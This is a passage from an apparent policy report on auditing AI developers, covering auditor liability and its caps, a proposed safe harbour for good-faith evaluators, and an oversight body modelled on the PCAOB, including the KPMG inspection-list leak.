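Suppose a firm earns $1 million from an audit and faces a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the firm would lose money on average even if the audit cost nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for this reason. Specialists may also prefer a salaried job at a developer to a partnership in a firm that could collapse.

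A legal cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure. German law limits what auditors of listed companies have to pay for ordinary negligence. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, Germany raised the limit from €4 million to €16 million. With a $16 million cap and the same 1 per cent chance, the expected loss in the example falls to $160,000. But victims whose losses exceeded the cap would have to recover the rest from the developer or bear it themselves.

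Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect auditors from liability if they acted in good faith, followed accepted practice and safeguarded confidential information. They want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm, so careless auditors would remain liable and an audit would not excuse the developer.

Developers could offer some of this protection without a new law by promising not to sue evaluators or close their accounts over honest testing that follows agreed rules. Such promises can't stop injured customers from suing, but they would remove one reason for evaluators to keep quiet about faults.

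### An overseer for AI auditors

Someone also has to decide whether an auditor followed accepted practice. The nonprofit oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It would inspect auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation.

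The body could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete for inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both AI development and auditing, to stop either industry from controlling it. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

Staff also move from oversight bodies to the firms they oversee. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 former and serving PCAOB employees passed it secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG used the lists to improve its inspection results, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. An AI overseer would need cooling-off rules for its inspectors, and could tell only a few of them which audits it plans to examine.

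The overseer would also recruit from the people it oversees. If a profession had 150 people able to lead difficult tests and 15 of them became inspectors, a tenth of that group would stop doing audits. The overseer could start with fewer by sending only one experienced evaluator on each inspection, along with accountants and lawyers, who can check for conflicts of interest, missing records and undisclosed payments.
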